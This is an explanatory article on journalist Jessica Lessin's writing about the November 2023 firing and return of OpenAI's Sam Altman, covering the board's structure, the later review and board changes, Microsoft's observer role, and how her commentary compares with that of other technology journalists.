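# Jessica Lessin on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

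## The crisis, and which writings about it are Lessin's

Jessica Lessin is an American journalist and the founder of The Information, a subscription news site about technology and business. Before starting it in 2013, she covered Silicon Valley for the Wall Street Journal for eight years. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Jessica Lessin*, she wrote nearly 1,000 articles for the paper, on companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, and was on a team of Pulitzer Prize finalists for a 2011 series on digital privacy. She still runs The Information as editor in chief and CEO, according to Roush (2026) in *The Information's Lessin explains its growth*.

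In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days OpenAI agreed to take him back. The Information broke much of the news of the crisis, and its reporters, columnists and guest writers wrote a great deal about it, but only two pieces in the public record carry Lessin's byline. On 28 November 2023, a week after the agreement on Altman's return, Efrati, Lessin and Holmes reported on the new board's plans in *OpenAI Isn't Expected to Offer Microsoft, Other Investors a Board Seat*. Lessin returned to the subject in early 2024 in a column of her own, *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?* Only subscribers can read past the opening paragraphs of either piece.

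### Who controlled OpenAI in November 2023

Shareholders in an ordinary company elect its directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Large investors often also ask for a board seat, meaning a directorship with a vote. OpenAI's investors could not elect its directors and had no board seats.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later created a business that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit stayed in charge. The nonprofit's board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to the investors.

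Ben Parr, a guest writer for The Information, described OpenAI's ownership structure in *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit. I Helped Do It*. The nonprofit, employees and investors other than Microsoft owned a holding company, which owned most of the for-profit business. Microsoft owned part of the business directly. The nonprofit controlled the business through a separate limited liability company that it also owned. A bigger stake therefore brought a bigger claim on profits but no say over who ran the business.

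Microsoft had pledged $13 billion, according to *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023). Efrati and colleagues named Khosla Ventures, Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital among the other shareholders. None of these investors had a seat on the nonprofit board.

OpenAI's board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University research center. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority was four, so removing Altman without his or Brockman's vote took all four of the others. Three more directors had left earlier in 2023. Had they stayed, the same four would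 have needed a fifth vote.

### From the firing to the return

The four removed Altman on a video call at about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, and announced it publicly minutes later. In their statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that they did not explain the lack of candor, though its recap misquoted the phrase as "less than candid". The four also took Brockman off the board, and he quit the company within hours, saying they had left him out of the decision. Three senior researchers also resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

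On Saturday OpenAI's management sent staff a memo that attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance". By that afternoon, The Information reported, investors were trying to get Altman reinstated. Altman was meanwhile talking about starting a new AI venture. The investors had reason to hurry because the firing threatened a sale of OpenAI shares, led by Thrive Capital, that valued the company at $86 billion.

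Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The directors had reportedly agreed in principle to reverse the firing before the talks faltered, according to Sherwood News' *Control Alt delete*. They instead appointed Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, joined by colleagues from OpenAI.

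The offer gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. On Monday they circulated a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed it. The signers included Sutskever, who had cast one of the four votes needed for the firing and now publicly regretted it.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Murati told staff that Altman had reached an agreement in principle to return. Efrati, in *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO*, counted four and a half days from the firing. The agreement created an initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an independent review of the firing, which outside lawyers finished in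 March 2024. OpenAI posted the news on X after midnight on the East Coast, so some accounts date the return to 22 November.

### Whose words are whose

A good deal of the writing associated with Lessin in coverage of the crisis is not hers. There are five kinds of text to distinguish: her signed column, the report she co-wrote, her staff's coverage, remarks on X or in recordings, and guest opinion.

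The signed column is the only one of these that gives her opinion in her words alone. The Information ran it in The Briefing, its weekday newsletter of news commentary, and in it she asked what had become of the promised new board and independent review. Not every column in The Briefing is hers. The newsletter's standing author line reads "By Martin Peers, Jessica Lessin and the team at The Information", but a single writer usually signs each edition. On 28 November 2023, about three hours after the co-written report appeared, The Information published an edition by Cory Weinberg titled *OpenAI's Troubled Youth*. Weinberg called Taylor and Summers "rhetorical graybeards" and said that OpenAI still had vacancies to fill, governance rules to set and a chief executive to investigate, themes close to those of Lessin's own column.

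Lessin shares the byline of the co-written report with two other journalists, and the report relies on what one unnamed person told them about the new board's plans. She shares responsibility for its accuracy, and its subject is evidence of what she thought worth reporting. Readers outside the newsroom can't tell who wrote which sentence, so its one interpretive remark, about safety coming ahead of investor returns, is a joint judgment.

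Her staff's coverage is by far the largest body of text. It includes Amir Efrati's account of the return and an earlier story by Jon Victor and others about disagreements over safety among OpenAI's employees. Lessin is responsible for such work as editor in chief, but that does not mean she wrote it or agrees with the people in it. For example, on Sunday 19 November The Information reported that Third Point, a hedge fund with a large holding in Microsoft, had accused OpenAI's board of "stunningly poor governance". A reader who remembers only the phrase and the outlet could easily mistake it for the editor's verdict.

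The X account @lessin belongs to Jessica Lessin's husband, Sam Lessin, a venture investor, but their shared surname makes his posts easy to mistake for hers. One of them, about ownership structures that need a "complicated flow chart", reads like something the founder of The Information might have written about OpenAI. Her own handle is @Jessicalessin, as account data at SuperX, a site that profiles X users, confirm; the profile text there names her as founder of The Information. Sam Lessin also has a profile page on The Information's site, which adds to the confusion. It lists him as a general partner at the investment firm Slow Ventures and, apparently as a joke, as an intern at The Information.

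Recordings are harder to attribute because Jessica and Sam Lessin both host the podcast *More or Less*, along with the entrepreneurs Dave and Brit Morin. The four discussed OpenAI at length during the crisis. Slow Ventures advertises the show as "Sam's Weekly Podcast" and lists "Jess" last among the participants, while The Information lists podcast episodes on Jessica Lessin's profile under her byline alone. Neither label shows who made a particular remark, so a line from the show counts as hers only if she says it in the recording.

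Misattributing guest opinion pieces to Lessin would do the most damage, because the guests took strong positions and some had money at stake. The clearest case is Vinod Khosla's article for The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Its photo caption calls Altman the "former CEO", which dates the article to before his return. Khosla argued that the wrong board can damage a company, and that an impressive title, such as Toner's, can give a director a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate. He blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Khosla thought the directors' misuse of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also defended founders,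 conceding that some abuse their position but arguing that the benefits from good founders far outweigh the risk from bad ones.

Khosla was OpenAI's first venture investor, and his firm still held its stake, as the note under his name discloses. The article is therefore an investor's case against directors who had just removed the chief executive he had backed, though that does not make his argument wrong.

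Parr and Tom Chavez also wrote as guests, and both were more concerned with what should come next. Parr, drawing on his own experience of separating a company from a nonprofit, wanted two boards, with the nonprofit keeping influence over the business but losing control of it. In *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, published on 14 December, Chavez (2023) traced the crisis to a power struggle between Altman and directors such as Toner. He concluded that a board out of line with management and investors brings chaos, but he still wanted checks on the company. According to the summary The Information ran under the headline, his board would include a scientist who studies the brain, another who works on computing across several disciplines, a philosopher of mind, a data ethics specialist and a political strategist.

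Lessin, or someone she employed, judged these pieces worth her readers' time. That isn't evidence that she agreed with them, and she could hardly have agreed with all three. Khosla thought worry about existential risk had already done harm in OpenAI's boardroom, whereas Chavez wanted to fill the board with people whose job is to worry about what AI does to minds and societies. Parr wanted to change what the nonprofit board controlled.

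All three guest articles found fault with a board that could act against the company's management and investors. Three are too few to show the outlet's preferences, though a long run of guest articles with that slant, and none against it, would be some evidence of them. Founders and investors are also the people most likely to send opinion articles to a Silicon Valley business publication.

Nothing connects the headline on Khosla's article to Lessin in particular, though it is a more tempting clue because editors usually write headlines. It states flatly that the board set AI back, while Khosla wrote only that the directors' beliefs "could have" done so. Somebody at The Information may have sharpened the claim, but editors routinely do that to opinion articles, whether or not they share the opinion.

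## Lessin on accountability and investor power

### The signed column

Lessin published *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?* about three months after the crisis. She mentions Sora, the video generator that OpenAI previewed on 15 February 2024, and OpenAI had announced new board members by 8 March, so the column dates from the three weeks in between.

Lessin began with the agreement that ended the crisis and brought Altman back. It promised a new board, without Altman at first, and an independent review of whether he had been candid with the old directors. She wrote that it might be a good time to check on both "because Altman has been busy". He was trying to raise billions of dollars for a joint venture to develop chips and data centers. He had previewed Sora, and he was still the main owner of OpenAI's venture fund. He was also overseeing new products, including a search engine and software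 that takes over a user's computer to carry out tasks.

Lessin leaves most of the criticism for readers to infer. In her opening, she doesn't say that the directors were late, that Altman had broken a promise or that any of his projects was improper. But she treats his busyness as a reason to check on the board, which makes sense only if some of his work needs overseeing, and "still the main owner" suggests she had expected the ownership to change. The headline sounds more impatient than the text. Headlines are usually poor evidence of a writer's opinion, but Lessin was also the editor in chief and could have changed this one.

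Her examples don't support the case equally well. The chip venture and the fund raise a conflict of interest, because Altman might have had a stake in businesses that dealt with OpenAI, and independent directors would normally have to approve those dealings. Launching products is a chief executive's job, and Lessin called Sora "stunning". The products belong on the list only if directors should also judge whether a product is safe to release. OpenAI's directors did have that power under guidelines the company released in December 2023, which let them overrule Altman even on whether to release an AI system smarter than humans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*. But Lessin's opening doesn't mention safety.

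Technically, OpenAI already had a new board of three. The company had called it "initial", as Fortune (2023) noted a week after the agreement on Altman's return, and Lessin and her two colleagues had reported that it would grow to nine, so six seats were empty in February 2024. In November, Casey Newton had already pointed to the board and the investigation as possible threats to Altman in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*. Lessin's contribution was to return to both when most of the attention had moved to OpenAI's products.

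She also took no side on the firing. She called the old directors' complaint an allegation and the affair a "governance crisis", a phrase that could be a criticism of Altman, of the directors or of the structure they worked in.

### What became of the board, the review and the fund

On 8 March 2024 The Information reported that the review was over and that Altman would rejoin the board with three new directors, news that Slashdot relayed in *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman and Adds Three Other Directors*. The new directors were Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation; and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment. The column is very unlikely to have caused these changes, since recruiting directors and finishing a legal investigation take longer than three weeks.

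The board now had seven members. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) judged in *OpenAI: The Board Expands* that Altman was firmly back in control. He added that the three new members had no known strong ties to Altman, so it wasn't obvious that the board would side with him in another crisis.

The review by the law firm WilmerHale gave a much less complete answer to Lessin's question, and OpenAI published only a summary of it. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down, the directors had acted within their discretion, and Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. In a statement OpenAI sent to the payments news site PYMNTS in response to a request for comment in May 2024, Taylor, the board's chair, added that the old directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements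 to investors, customers or business partners.

Taylor's list does not include statements to the board. Lessin had described the review as an inquiry into whether Altman had been candid with the directors, but neither the summary nor Taylor's statement says whether he had been.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, gave her own answer that May on a TED podcast. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the venture fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Toner was defending her own decision, so her account needs some caution. But Taylor's statement doesn't contradict it, because he was ruling out motives for the firing, not describing what Altman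 had told the directors.

By then Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. A regulatory filing dated 29 March 2024 showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner there. OpenAI said that it had always meant Altman's ownership to be temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Even if both statements are true, the directors needed to know who owned it. The fund turned out to be the item on Lessin's list most closely connected to the alleged lack of candor.

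The review came under scrutiny again in 2026, when Ronan Farrow investigated Altman for the New Yorker. Farrow said in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* (2026) that WilmerHale's findings had been kept out of writing. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, thought the article was mostly fair but tended to make things look suspicious. He highlighted a dispute over the lawyers' oral briefings and some directors' view that OpenAI might need another investigation. Lessin had asked where the review was, and two years after it ended, outsiders still couldn't check its findings.

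Farrow also questioned how well the board documents its own decisions. By his account, one director apparently wanted to vote no at a meeting about OpenAI's conversion from its original nonprofit form. A lawyer warned that this could attract too much scrutiny, and the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI disputes this. If Farrow is right, even the minutes are unreliable evidence of how closely the directors were overseeing the company.

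The conversion left the nonprofit with considerable formal power. In February 2025, after a group led by Elon Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, OpenAI was considering special voting rights that would let the nonprofit board overrule other investors, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. OpenAI completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the new company's shares and the right to appoint and remove its directors. But almost the same people sat on both boards, so if the foundation's directors had dismissed the company's board, they would mostly have been removing themselves. Lessin's question about who was on the board therefore mattered even more after the conversion than when she asked it.

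### Does a board without investors put safety first?

In the co-written report of 28 November 2023, Efrati and colleagues said that neither Microsoft nor any other shareholder was expected to get a board seat. They called this "a sign that the board will prioritize safety practices ahead of investor returns". The three journalists warned that "things could change", but they gave no such warning about this interpretation and did not attribute the interpretation to their unnamed source.

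The interpretation depends on three assumptions:

1. Directors who represent investors would press for higher returns.
2. OpenAI will sometimes have to choose between returns and safety.
3. A board without investors will then choose safety.

The report gave some support for the first claim. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Won't Give Microsoft a Board Seat*, shareholders' representatives could come into conflict with OpenAI's mission. That is plausible, since a venture capitalist on the board would have obligations to their firm's investors as well as to the mission. The second claim is hard to dispute, since longer testing, for example, delays a product and its revenue.

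The third assumption is the weak one, because keeping investors off a board removes one source of pressure for returns but doesn't add anyone who will press for safety. Directors with no shares may still want the company to grow quickly, beat its rivals or please its employees, who at OpenAI owned shares.

The old board had no investors on it either, so leaving them off the new one continued an existing policy and could not by itself signal a new priority. And if Taylor described the review correctly, the old board fired Altman for reasons other than product safety. The report supports the more modest conclusion that investors had just helped bring Altman back but had not gained votes on the board.

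The people who joined the board are better evidence of its priorities than the people who were kept off it. On the day the co-written report appeared, Greg Lau, who advises companies on their boards at RSR Partners, told Fortune that OpenAI needed directors who knew more about AI and the debate over its future. The March 2024 appointments didn't provide them. As far as Mowshowitz could tell, the three outsiders lacked technical understanding of AI and had never taken a public position on its safety. In August 2024 the board added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist whose research includes AI safety. By then Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, had resigned, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His complaint covered several years, so the new board was not solely to blame, but nine months after the report there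 was little evidence for the report's prediction.

Another objection is that Microsoft didn't need a board seat to get its way. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues during the crisis. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Thomas Hayes, chairman of the hedge fund Great Hill Capital, doubted that leaving Microsoft off the board would be OpenAI's choice. He said Microsoft "will have something to say about it", given how much money it had invested. Fortune, discussing the no-seat news on 29 November, expected the tension and uncertainty behind the crisis to continue and did not see a victory for safety. It thought this instability could annoy Microsoft and make OpenAI's customers wonder whether they were backing the right company.

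But only directors vote. Microsoft could not reverse the firing, though it could make it very damaging to OpenAI. The old directors had to agree to Altman's return, and they won concessions in exchange. Carrying out the threat to hire away most of the staff would also have hurt Microsoft, because it would have wrecked a company in which Microsoft had invested billions. Such a threat might save a chief executive's job, but it is much less useful in an argument over whether to test a model for another month, the kind of decision where safety and returns most often conflict. It matters in those decisions that investors have no vote, so Microsoft's leverage is a weaker objection to the report than the lack of anyone on the board to speak for safety.

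A single seat would not have protected Altman in November 2023. With a Microsoft director, the board would have had seven members, and the four who removed him would still have been a majority. With two investor directors, it would have had eight members and needed five votes, so the firing would have failed if both had sided with Altman. A seat would not have guaranteed Microsoft any warning either, since the four had left out even the board's chairman.

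### Microsoft's time as a board observer

In *Microsoft Eyes Seat on OpenAI's Revamped Board* (2023), Holmes and Clark reported that Microsoft might take a board seat or become a board observer if Altman came back. They also reported that Nadella was personally helping Murati, then interim chief executive, in the talks, and that Microsoft would consider investing in Altman's new venture if the talks failed. Lessin had no part in that story, though Holmes shared a byline with her on 28 November.

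A day after the co-written report, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on its board. The prediction about seats was therefore right, but Microsoft still gained something. The firing had "blindsided" OpenAI's investors, according to the co-written report, and an observer can hear what the directors discuss in their meetings. That is useful to a company whose products depend on OpenAI's models, even if it has no say in the outcome.

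Microsoft gave up its observer role in July 2024, saying that the new board had made progress and an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain were examining the partnership at the time, and having an observer on OpenAI's board made it harder for Microsoft to argue that the two companies were independent. Regulators' interest probably influenced the decision at least as much as the board's progress. Apple, which was reportedly due to get its own observer, did not take up the role.

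Microsoft's stake gave it no more formal control after OpenAI's 2025 conversion than before. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, slightly more than the nonprofit, but the nonprofit kept the right to choose the directors.

### Lessin's podcast notes

Lessin also commented on OpenAI in the short notes she writes to introduce episodes of *More or Less*. These notes are a safer guide to her opinions than quotations from the show, which may be another host's. Slow Ventures, for example, has a page of quotations from the show that are all Sam Lessin's. The difference matters most when the subject is investor power, because Jessica Lessin called herself the only host who was not a venture capitalist in April 2024.

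In her note of 22 November 2023, she introduced an emergency episode, *Sam Altman: Religious Cult Leader or CEO?*, which the four hosts had recorded hours before The Information broke the news of Altman's return. She wrote that they had got to the root of why the chaos was "like nothing we've seen before in business". In one segment they considered how they would vote on Altman if they were OpenAI's directors, but she doesn't give her answer in the note. She similarly wrote in the column that OpenAI had "nearly collapsed overnight".

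Lessin missed the recording of the next episode about AI, published on 1 December, but still wrote the note. She liked that the discussion moved from "abstract questions about the future of AI" to the technology's present effects. This preference may help explain why her column focuses on fundraising, ownership and products, and why its opening doesn't mention the long-term dangers that worried some of the former directors, though a single remark about one episode is weak evidence.

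Lessin came closer to stating a principle of accountability in a note from October 2023, before the crisis. Criticizing the New York Times for its coverage of the war between Israel and Hamas, she wrote that mistakes are acceptable but that leaders must "own up to—and fix—them". By that standard, both Altman and the directors who fired him owed the public an explanation. However, she did not apply the standard to OpenAI herself, and editors have particular reasons to demand corrections from other editors.

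On 23 February 2024, around the time of the column, Lessin listed the subjects on her mind as Reddit, OpenAI and "investors that don't see eye to eye with CEOs". She didn't say which investors she meant or whether she thought they were right. When Toner gave her account of the firing that May, Lessin was away again and missed the episode released three days later. In June she and her co-hosts interviewed Vinod Khosla for an hour, with OpenAI among the topics. She highlighted her attempt to question him about how media owners can protect their intellectual property, a subject on which a publisher and an investor in OpenAI have opposing interests.

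Two weeks later, the hosts graded a year of their predictions. Lessin's introduction included the question "Will Sam Altman be toast?" The prediction was easy to grade because Altman was still chief executive and back on the board, but Lessin did not say whether he should have held those positions.

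## How her commentary compares with that of other technology journalists

Several technology writers judged the crisis as it unfolded. Eric Newcomer, who writes the newsletter Newcomer about startups and venture capital, urged patience in *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* over the weekend of 18–19 November 2023, before Microsoft said it would hire Altman. On Monday 20 November, with Altman apparently on his way to Microsoft, Casey Newton published *OpenAI's alignment problem* in Platformer, and Ben Thompson, who analyzes technology companies' strategies, published *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* in Stratechery. Kara Swisher, a podcast host who has covered Silicon Valley for three decades, posted news and opinions on X from the day of the firing. She gave a longer account in an interview with the podcast company CAFE after Altman's return.

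Lessin's two pieces came later, and she took no known position on most of what the others were arguing about.

| Writer | Was the board right to act? | Did it act well? | Was the structure at fault? | What did Microsoft's part show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, 18–19 Nov 2023 | Perhaps: its loss of trust in Altman was serious | No | No | Investors were pressing the board to give in |
| Newton, 20 Nov 2023 | Right to worry, but it had other options | No | Only partly | Big companies would now build AI for profit |
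| Thompson, 20 Nov 2023 | It was entitled to | It kept to its convictions but had no leverage | Yes | Microsoft held the money and the technology |
| Swisher, late Nov 2023 | No | No | Partly, but the directors were worse | The firing made Microsoft stronger |
| Lessin, Nov 2023 and early 2024 | No known position | No known position | No known position | Co-written report only: no board seat expected |

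### Was the board right to act?

Thompson came closest to defending the board. OpenAI's charter put the mission ahead of profit, so directors who thought Altman was failing the mission could fire him, and in Thompson's view they were doing their job. He didn't say whether they were right about Altman. He opposes people who expect AI to end in disaster, and he admitted he was wary of an account of the weekend that fitted his own opinions so well.

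Newcomer had more evidence about Altman himself. His sources told him that some directors felt unable to oversee OpenAI because they couldn't believe what Altman said. He also cited three earlier splits. The founders of Anthropic, a rival AI developer, had left OpenAI, Elon Musk had fallen out with Altman, and one source said that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman once ran, had asked him to leave.

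The three splits are weaker evidence than they look. Thompson, citing a report by Semafor, wrote that Musk left after trying and failing to take OpenAI over, which would be little evidence about Altman's honesty. People can also leave a company over its strategy without thinking its chief executive is a liar. The directors' complaint is stronger evidence, because Helen Toner later made it publicly. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* quotes her saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. But Toner or another director may have been the source of what Newcomer heard, so the two accounts may not be independent.

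Newton was more troubled by Altman's other businesses. Altman had launched Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs, and was reportedly raising money for a technology fund and a new chip company. Newton thought the chip company posed an obvious conflict because OpenAI's board existed to keep AI development cautious, and more chips could speed it up. Even so, he thought the directors might have dealt with this without firing Altman.

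Swisher considered much the same activity part of a chief executive's job. She and Newton disagreed more about what OpenAI was than about Altman. Exploring a chip business is normal for the head of a startup but much harder to defend for someone who answers to a nonprofit with a duty to be careful. Newton's view fits OpenAI's charter better, though Swisher's is closer to how the company behaved by 2023.

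She also said she had no idea what the directors meant by a lack of candor. Yet in the same interview she suspected that Altman had been "sneaky" in trying to get Toner off the board. If he was, the directors' complaint would cover that kind of behavior.

Her explanation of the firing shifted too. On CNN, according to Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?*, she rejected the idea of a fight between people who wanted to go faster and people who wanted more safety, calling it "a false dichotomy". In the CAFE interview, she said directors worried about AI doom had gained control of the board, although she thought there were other motives too.

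In mid-2024, the critic Paris Marx accused Kara Swisher of spreading Altman's version of events during the crisis. Marx's article in Disconnect, *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart*, pointed out that she says in her memoir that she likes him. Swisher had also called the board "incompetent" on CNN and urged the directors to resign. Marx can't show that friendship caused any of this. But Swisher did treat the directors' failure to give a reason as a sign that they had no good one, and Toner's later account makes that look hasty.

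### Did it act well?

Newcomer wrote that OpenAI's directors had bungled their public statements and needed to explain themselves better, though he didn't want them to give in just to escape the pressure. Newton wrote that they had "failed entirely" as stewards of OpenAI as an institution. Swisher called the directors inexperienced and said that Microsoft had learned of the firing about a minute beforehand.

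Newcomer and Newton disagreed about whether better conduct by the board would have helped. Newcomer's advice assumes that a good explanation could have won the directors time. Newton thought the directors could never have won a fight with Altman, however well they explained themselves, because he was so popular and ChatGPT had made the nonprofit an afterthought for most of the staff. The staff's finances support Newton's view, since many employees stood to make money from the share sale that the firing had put at risk, and no explanation from the board would have changed that. Disconnect cites Washington Post reporting that employees also felt pressure from colleagues to sign the letter demanding Altman's return.

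A week later, in his second piece for Platformer, Newton reported why the directors had prepared so badly. Once they had a majority, they rushed to act before Altman found out, because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. The rush left them with no plan for the staff's disbelief. Newton thought moving fast had made both the firing and Altman's return possible.

He gave the directors more credit for the negotiations. Altman's side had at first demanded that every director resign. By holding out for a few days, the directors won the concessions in the final agreement and a say in choosing new members. That is a fair defense of how they ended the crisis, but it doesn't justify the way they fired Altman.

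### Was the nonprofit structure at fault?

Thompson mainly blamed OpenAI's nonprofit structure. He argued that OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing power but, as a nonprofit, couldn't raise ordinary venture capital, so it gave Microsoft a permanent license to its technology in exchange for computing credits. When the directors fired Altman, Microsoft could offer jobs to him and his colleagues and keep using the technology it had licensed. In his view, a board set up to keep AI safe had come close to handing OpenAI's work to one of the world's largest companies. Thompson concluded that self-interest aligns people with a company more reliably than a written mission does.

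The weak point in Thompson's argument is that he blames the nonprofit form for a problem that comes largely from the price of computing. Anthropic wasn't a nonprofit, yet he noted that it had made deals with Google and Amazon and looked shaky as an independent company. The nonprofit form did put people with no financial stake in charge of staff and investors who had a large one. This difference in stakes, more than the license, made the staff's threat to leave so dangerous.

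Newton was reluctant to blame OpenAI's nonprofit structure and explained why the founders had chosen it. They had considered a government project, which they thought unworkable, and a venture-backed startup, which would have put a very powerful technology in the hands of one for-profit company. He compared OpenAI to Mozilla, the nonprofit whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. Swisher made the same comparison but thought a nonprofit board on top of a business was bound to cause tension. Mozilla's example is only partly reassuring, since Mozilla never had to raise billions of dollars from investors.

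Newcomer offered a simpler defense, that a nonprofit board is supposed to be able to frustrate investors. Altman had cited the nonprofit's control when he told Congress that OpenAI was committed to safety. Newcomer asked why people who had accepted that reassurance should object when the board used its power. Teddy Schleifer of the news site Puck, writing shortly before Altman's return, agreed that the structure had worked as intended. He reported that some people privately blamed investors for agreeing to it.

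Newcomer and Schleifer are right that the board did what its design allowed. But Thompson's objection still holds, because a board also needs to be able to enforce its decisions, and this one couldn't.

### What did Microsoft's part show?

Within hours of Microsoft's announcement, Thompson wrote that one could say the company had just acquired OpenAI for nothing, with no risk of an antitrust case. That judgment lasted about two days, because the staff never moved. His account of Microsoft's leverage held up better. He also admitted he had been wrong to praise the partnership without worrying enough that Microsoft was building its products on technology from an organization that didn't have to answer to it.

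Newton called Microsoft a "minority investor" and was more concerned about the consequences for AI than for Microsoft. He feared that such a public failure would stop companies from trying structures other than the usual for-profit one. Newcomer had raised a similar worry before the job offer. He wrote that if Altman left and took the staff with him, the board might end up giving Altman more power over AI at another company.

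Swisher thought the firing had first embarrassed Microsoft and then strengthened it. She expected the company to get a board seat or an observer. The Information, in a report Lessin co-wrote, predicted that Microsoft would not get a seat. Microsoft got an observer, which was consistent with both forecasts, but The Information's was more useful because it was more specific.

### Where Lessin fits

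It is fairer to compare Lessin's early 2024 column with what others wrote after Altman returned than with columns written in a weekend with hardly any facts. Newton's second piece, published about three months before her column, is the closest match because it deals with the same two measures.

Newton also went further than Lessin did in her opening. He warned that OpenAI might never publish the review's findings, and wondered what investigators could find that would persuade such loyal employees that Altman should go. The warning proved accurate, since OpenAI released only a summary. Mowshowitz, discussing the New Yorker's 2026 account, wrote that the review had dealt only with narrow claims of possible crimes. Lessin asked whether the review was making progress, but its scope and publication turned out to matter more.

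Two of her colleagues had also raised the subject before she did. Cory Weinberg mentioned both the vacant seats and the investigation in his November 2023 column for The Information. He wrote that the choice of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had "mercifully" helped end the crisis, though he was plainly puzzled by Summers. On 17 January, Palazzolo (2024) observed in *The Nonprofit Versus For-Profit OpenAI Powder Keg* that the board had little to show for nearly two months of looking for new directors. Lessin's column came at least four weeks later, when the delay was better evidence of a problem than it had been in November.

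In *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (Columbia Journalism Review, 30 November 2023), Mathew Ingram didn't regard Altman's return as a complete victory, because Altman had lost his board seat and faced an investigation. But he thought that the people who wanted faster AI development had won, since Toner and Ilya Sutskever, two of the strongest voices for caution, had left the board. Lessin's concern with the board and the review is consistent with his first point, but she has no known view on the second. Ingram doesn't mention Lessin, whose column appeared months later.

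### Do scoops leave less room for opinion?

Lessin may have held back for commercial reasons. The Information relies on exclusive news to sell subscriptions, and if she had blamed Altman or the board, people on that side might have been less willing to talk to her reporters. Three of the six pieces that The Information listed for 28 November 2023 were labelled "Exclusive". Its staff were also busy. In a newsletter that weekend titled *120 Sleepless Hours*, Jon Steinberg wrote that the reporters and editors had needed the Thanksgiving holiday to sleep.

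But the other three pieces listed for that day, including Weinberg's, were newsletters. The Information was still publishing pointed commentary in April 2026, when Peers, in *OpenAI’s Never-Ending Soap Opera*, doubted that Altman and his finance chief could credibly appear together before investors. In her own opinion column, The Takeaway, Lessin (2026) argued in *Altman, Amodei and Why the Pragmatic Survive* that the most successful chief executives are more pragmatic than zealous, so she is evidently willing to generalize about the people her reporters cover.

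Other journalists took sides during the crisis itself while also reporting scoops or selling subscriptions. Swisher broke stories while calling for the directors to go. Newton criticized the board and, a week later, reported that it had considered Taylor as a director before the firing. Newcomer used confidential sources to support an argument that he expected to be unpopular in Silicon Valley. Thompson also sells subscriptions, and his main product is analysis.

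Lessin's job may explain her commentary better than her business model does. Newton, Newcomer and Thompson built their publications around their own judgment, whereas she runs a newsroom and can leave commentary to Weinberg or Peers. This explanation is plausible, but one editor is too small a sample to test it.

Schleifer also explained journalists' behavior by saying that many of them, himself included, liked Altman, who made time for them and understood their egos. This may help explain why so much of the coverage was dismissive of the board, but it didn't determine what every reporter wrote. Schleifer still asked readers to consider that the directors might have been right, and Newton criticized Altman's side businesses days after interviewing him. Lessin's published work on the crisis doesn't show whether personal goodwill affected her.

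The business model more clearly affects what the public can read. Newton's, Newcomer's and Thompson's November pieces are free in full, while Lessin's column is paywalled after its opening. Columnists often save their verdict for the end, so some of the apparent difference between her and the others may come from how much of each piece is free to read.
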